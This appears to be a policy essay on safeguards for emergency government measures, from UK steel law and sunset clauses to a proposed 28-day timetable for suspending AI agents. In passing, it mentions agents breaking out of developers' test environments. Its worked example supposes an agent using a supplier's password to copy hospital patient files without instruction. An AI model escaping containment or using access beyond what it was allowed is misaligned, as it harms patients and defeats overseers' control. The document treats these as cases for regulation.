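Publishing reasons and evidence at the start would have shown sooner that the cases for India's banking circular and the American survey of miners were weak. This takes only a few hours, since officials should have the evidence before they act. But a skilled drafter can make a weak case sound strong, so officials should publish the figures as well as the argument. Readers could use the FAA's monthly drone counts, for example, to check its claim that the danger was growing.

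JUSTICE, the legal charity, wanted ministers to publish their legal advice on fast-tracked bills too, because the advice might show that their case was weaker than they admitted in public. The committee thought this went beyond its inquiry. In the steel debate, a peer asked about the Attorney General's advice and the minister declined to discuss it.

A narrow target prevents officials from using one emergency to settle other matters. Italy, for example, used a decree about garage rules to freeze hire-car licences. The steel emergency concerned one company, yet the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) lets ministers give directions to any steel firm with assets at risk in England. Narrowing a measure may take a day of drafting, and it may make evasion easier, since a developer could release nearly the same AI agent under another name. An order should therefore specify the agent's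 capabilities as well as its name.

Singapore's delivery riders and the European environmental groups were not heard because officials consulted only the people they thought they needed. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society suggested to the 2009 inquiry that each department keep a list of people to contact in a hurry. Lord Baker, who as home secretary had hurried through the Dangerous Dogs Act, would have accepted a backbench committee quickly hearing a reasonable number of key witnesses. The House of Lords Constitution Committee thought some consultation was possible before the first main debate "in all but the most extreme circumstances".

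A hearing takes a day or two, but its fairness depends on who is invited. For AI, the invitees should include hospitals, small firms and others who use the product, because they have more to lose from a sudden stop than officials may realise. If an AI agent is still inside somebody's network, officials should stop it first and hold the hearing the next day.

### The dispute over sunset clauses

A fixed end date would have helped with Italy's licence freeze and India's banking circular. Witnesses to the 2009 inquiry disagreed about whether every fast-tracked law should have one.

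Bradley argued that a government should be allowed to fast-track a law only if it accepts a sunset clause, which would require it to give Parliament another chance to examine the law. Liberty, a civil liberties group, thought sunset clauses were especially important for laws that affect human rights. JUSTICE called them necessary but not sufficient.

Lord Baker thought sunset clauses "quite draconian". He preferred a report to Parliament on how well the law was working after two years, and again two years later. The government wanted to judge each bill separately. Baroness Royall argued that people sometimes need the certainty of a lasting law, an argument also made against ending the steel powers.

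The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended a presumption in favour of sunset clauses, with ministers explaining any exception. It has since taken a firmer position, stating in its compilation of standards that it is inappropriate to fast-track changes meant to be permanent.

The argument that end dates create uncertainty is strong when people depend on the measure, as steelworkers and Britain's scooter rental firms do. It is much weaker for a ban, because an end date gives the banned company more certainty. A ban may expire before the problem is solved, but that risk is a reason for a minister to seek renewal, not to omit the end date.

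A fuller procedure for renewal stops officials from extending a measure as easily as they made it. British ministers were able to do this with the scooter trials. The Law Society proposed that Parliament should normally have to approve each renewal, while the Hansard Society wanted the government to pass a new law at ordinary speed.

The 2026 bill on steel nationalisation raised the same issue. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP, objected that ministers could extend its sunset date by regulations "over and over again", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He thought they should have to return with a new bill. The Lords did not go that far, but they limited each extension to two years, so ministers must seek approval regularly, Westminster Brief reports. The bill became law in July (UK Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, 2026).

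Requiring a fuller procedure for renewal does not delay the first measure, but officials have to start preparing for it almost at once. Legislators usually can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and ministers may avoid renewal by letting one order lapse and issuing another. Preventing this needs a rule like the one the US Supreme Court applied to the SEC's repeated trading suspensions, that the same facts cannot support a new order.

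### Review, replies and compensation

Witnesses to the 2009 inquiry proposed reviewing fast-tracked laws within six months to a year. That is faster than most courts but much too slow for an order that suspends a product. Such an order needs a reviewer who can lift it within days.

Review barely slows an intervention if the order stays in force while the review takes place. But a reviewer who hears only the government's side may approve nearly everything. Isabella Sankey of Liberty thought it unhelpful to rely on one person to review anti-terrorism laws, and preferred a committee. Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, valued the same reviewer as a "trusted external auditor". A committee takes longer to convene, so a sensible compromise for AI would be a judge sitting with two technical experts.

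American agencies often invite comments on a hurried rule and never answer them. Requiring replies after the rule takes effect would address this without delaying the rule. But officials are reluctant to change a rule they have already defended. A deadline for replies also does little if nothing happens when officials miss it, so the rule could lapse if they do not publish their answers in time.

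Compensation matters when a mistake has cost somebody money. A small refund, like the one the FAA offered hobbyists, does not help a company that has lost its bank account or its customers. Under the steel Act, ministers "may" compensate people for losses. Baroness Jones told peers that a payout was unlikely, because ministers would use the powers to protect the company's assets. The Act also bars lawsuits against people who obey directions, so anyone they harm by doing so may have to rely on the minister's discretion for compensation. Sobel proposed a better arrangement for AI, in which the High Court could order compensation.

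If the government might have to pay compensation for an order, ministers may hesitate when they should act, and the money could reward a company whose carelessness caused the incident. Compensating customers first, and the company only if the evidence against it was wrong, would reduce both problems. Officials should also correct any errors as prominently as they announced the order, since a false accusation of hacking could do more lasting damage than a month without sales.

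### Standing powers or improvised bills

Parliament can pass these safeguards in advance as part of a standing power, or put them into a bill written during the emergency. Passing them in advance lets members debate the triggers and limits at normal speed, and lets companies find out what an order would require. A minister could then act within hours, without recalling Parliament.

Improvised bills tend to be broad because nobody has time to make them precise. Under the steel Act, a minister can intervene if it "appears" to them that assets are at risk and they consider intervention to be in the public interest. Disobeying a direction can lead to two years in prison. Baroness Jones gave the speed of drafting as one reason for leaving out an end date.

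One advantage of improvised bills over standing powers is that Parliament decides after seeing the emergency, instead of having to imagine it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepts delegated powers only when ministers can clearly anticipate and define how they will use them. Doing so is difficult for AI. Sobel's clause, for example, might not have covered the agents that broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments.

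Ministers may also use a standing power too readily, as two Canadian courts found had happened with the Emergencies Act. In Britain, witnesses to the 2009 inquiry disagreed about the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations. Dickson thought its safeguards were appropriate. Clive Walker, a specialist in terrorism law, doubted that its limits were as robust as the government claimed, and Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE thought the test for using it should be more objective.

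Strict limits on one emergency power are of little use if ministers have a looser one available. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use the Act against Covid-19. It made England's lockdown rules under public health powers that Parliament had added in 2008, which allowed up to 28 days before a vote. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked in 2008 for the safeguards in those powers to match those in the Act.

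For AI, the choice between a standing power and a bill should depend on the length and scope of the intervention. A standing power suits a short suspension of a particular system, because the minister needs to act within hours and a mistake lasts only weeks. A longer intervention, or one aimed at a whole class of systems, should require a bill. Regular reports on new kinds of incident, which Sobel also proposed, would show Parliament when the definitions were out of date.

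British ministers have not settled on a power to intervene rapidly in AI. In early September 2026 they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later, Slashdot, quoting the BBC, reported that they had rejected an emergency shutdown power (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

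### What is harder about AI

#### Secret evidence

An explanation of how an agent broke into a hospital can also teach others to do it. The powers to give national security directions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill raise this problem. In February 2026 a minister told a Commons committee that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions even if they were redacted. Nine days later, the minister wrote that the government would normally lay copies before Parliament, and that where national security prevented this, other options "could be used", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). That wording does not oblige the government to use them.

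British courts partly solve this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of people who may not see it. Special advocates can rarely discuss the evidence with the people they represent, so they may miss an innocent explanation. This is less of a problem with AI because much of the evidence is likely to come from the developer's own records of what the agent did, and the developer can respond to it in a closed hearing. Its customers and the public would first see a summary, then the full reasons on a date set in the order, after the hospital had fixed the weakness.

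#### Few independent experts

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, who is also setting up a team to respond to major incidents involving agents. These specialists and the new team are the most likely to advise a minister to suspend an agent, so they should not also review the decision. Many others with the right skills work for AI companies, which might gain from a rival's suspension or fear that their own agents will be suspended next.

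The government could recruit reviewers before any incident, mainly from universities, and pay them a retainer. They would need security clearance, which can take months, and would have to declare any funding from AI companies. Even a small pool would be better than searching for experts after an incident has begun.

#### Foreign developers

Even if the government's October clause applies to developers abroad, as Smith expects, a developer with no staff or customers in Britain has little reason to obey. When ministers rejected a kill switch, they similarly argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere.

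That argument is right about an attacker who runs a model abroad, but it is weaker when the danger comes from a product that British organisations have bought, because the minister can order them to disconnect it even if the developer ignores the minister. Such an order places most of the burden on customers, which strengthens the case for hearing and compensating them.

Regulators may also have to share evidence across borders. According to Telecompaper, the government has proposed limiting information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could therefore share evidence with American authorities but apparently not with Chinese ones, although Chinese developers supply some of the models Britain uses.

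#### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no order can recall those copies. A suspension issued after release can still stop hospitals from using the model, but criminals can ignore it. It therefore does less good than one issued before release, and it mostly burdens people who obey the law.

There is good reason to let officials briefly delay a model's release, even when the evidence is too weak to justify a long ban. They cannot undo the release if the model proves dangerous, whereas a mistaken delay would set the developer back a few weeks. But a minister who could delay every new model would in effect be running a licensing system that Parliament never approved. Allowing only one delay per model, and requiring evidence about that particular model, would limit this power.

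### A worked example

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that British firms use for email and bookings. A hospital discovers that the agent, without being told to, has used a supplier's password to enter the hospital's records system and copy patient files. Other hospitals use the same supplier. Parliament has already given the minister a standing power to suspend a single AI system for up to 28 days.

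The order suspends the current version of the agent in Britain, and any other version with the same access to outside networks. It does not affect the company's chatbot. Clinics can still send appointment reminders through the agent if a staff member approves each one. The timetable runs from the day of the order.

| Day | Step | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The minister signs the order, gives the company full reasons and publishes a summary with the evidence that is safe to release. Comments open. | The order does not take effect |
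| 1 | The company, the hospital and some of the agent's customers give evidence by video | The order lapses at the end of day 2 unless the hearing has taken place |
| 3 | A judge and two independent experts decide whether the evidence supports the order | The judge ends or narrows it |
| 7 | The minister reports to Parliament | The order lapses |
| 10 | Comments close | Officials may ignore late comments |
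| 14 | The company submits a fix, and government specialists begin testing it | The suspension continues |
| 18 | The minister publishes answers to the comments | The order lapses |
| 21 | The judge hears the test results and can lift the order early | The order continues to day 28 |
| 28 | The order expires | Both Houses must have voted to renew it, once, up to day 90 |

The seven-day report comes from Sobel's clause, and the 28-day limit is the one that applied to the British Treasury's order against Bank Mellat. The final limit of 90 days is close to the three months that European data protection law allows for an urgent order. After 90 days, the minister would need the ordinary procedure or a new law. If Parliament were in recess, ministers would have to recall it or let the order lapse.

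Early review is worth having even though judges make mistakes. Suppose the suspension costs British customers £200,000 a day and there is a 30 per cent chance that the order is wrong because a person stole the files without the agent's involvement. If the order runs for its full 28 days without review, the expected cost of error is 30 per cent of £5.6 million, or £1.68 million. If a judge identifies and lifts two-thirds of wrong orders on day 3, the expected cost falls by £1 million to £680,000.

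The judge may also lift a correct order by mistake. If this happens to one in ten correct orders, the overall chance of the mistake is 7 per cent, and the review is worth having unless freeing a dangerous agent would do more than about £14 million of damage. The expected harm could be far higher for an agent that could shut down a power grid, so the judge should be able to narrow an order against such an agent on day 3 but should need stronger evidence to lift it. These numbers are invented, but any government designing a review would face the same choice.

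### Italy's order and Britain's clause against the timetable

The table compares the two real measures with this timetable to show where each would have needed to change. The British clause gives ministers a power they have not yet used, so its column mostly describes how they sought that power.

| Safeguard | Italian order against ChatGPT, 2023 | British clause on AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
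| Reasons and evidence | Given, but most were unrelated to the leak | A stated aim |
| Narrow target | One company, but all its handling of data about people in Italy | Developers anywhere in the world, according to Smith |
| Quick hearing | None before the order; talks followed | After Parliament grants the power |
| End date | None | None |
| Fuller renewal | None needed, since the order had no end date | None needed, for the same reason |
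| Review within days | No automatic review; OpenAI could appeal to a court | No automatic review; courts can review the regulations |
| Answers to comments | No public comments | Depends on the consultation |
| Compensation or correction | No scheme in the order | Depends on the regulations |

Under the timetable, OpenAI would have given its account the day after Italy's order, and a judge would have reviewed the evidence two days later. The judge might well have narrowed the order, because the leak was already ten days old and the legal basis for training ChatGPT could wait for the full investigation. Children's access was a better reason for urgency, but suspending access only for users who could not show their age might have dealt with it.

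The timetable would also have ended the order on 27 April, the day before ChatGPT returned. OpenAI might have waited for the order to expire instead of giving people a way to object to the use of their data. An end date weakens a regulator's bargaining position, so Italy's authority would have needed a way to renew the order. A court could approve the renewal, which would be better than a vote in parliament because European law requires data protection authorities to be independent of politicians.

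Britain's clause falls short mainly because Parliament had to approve the power before ministers had worked out how to use it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee objects to powers that ministers request only because they have not yet made the policy decisions. It suggests publishing draft regulations alongside a bill to show members what the power is for, which ministers could have done when they tabled the clause. The committee also considers it inappropriate for ministers to create new forms of sanction by regulation, and Smith expects ministers to be able to punish companies that refuse an inspection.

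Ministers could still write the hearing, the review and the 28-day limit into the regulations, but a later minister could remove them by making new regulations, probably with little debate, when a crisis made them inconvenient. If the safeguards were in the Act itself, a minister would normally have to ask Parliament for a new law to remove them.
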